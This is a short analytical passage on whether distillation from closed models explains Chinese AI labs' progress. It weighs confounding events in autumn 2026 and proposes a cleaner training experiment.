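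In October 2026, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek was struggling with the obstacles closed developers had put up. The estimated lag of Chinese models grew that autumn, as we would expect if they had depended on distillation. But the US government also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases for lack of processors. American developers released much stronger models in the same weeks. Any of these changes could have widened the gap on its own.

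A cleaner experiment would train one large base model twice, with and without a closed model's outputs, and then give both versions the same reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek comparison comes closest, but it used an open teacher and a mid-sized student, and the version without demonstrations got no other SFT instead. Until someone runs the cleaner experiment at the scale of Kimi K3, the most defensible reading is that distillation can speed up early post-training considerably. It can't replace pretraining, and there is little sign that it replaces the long reinforcement learning afterwards.
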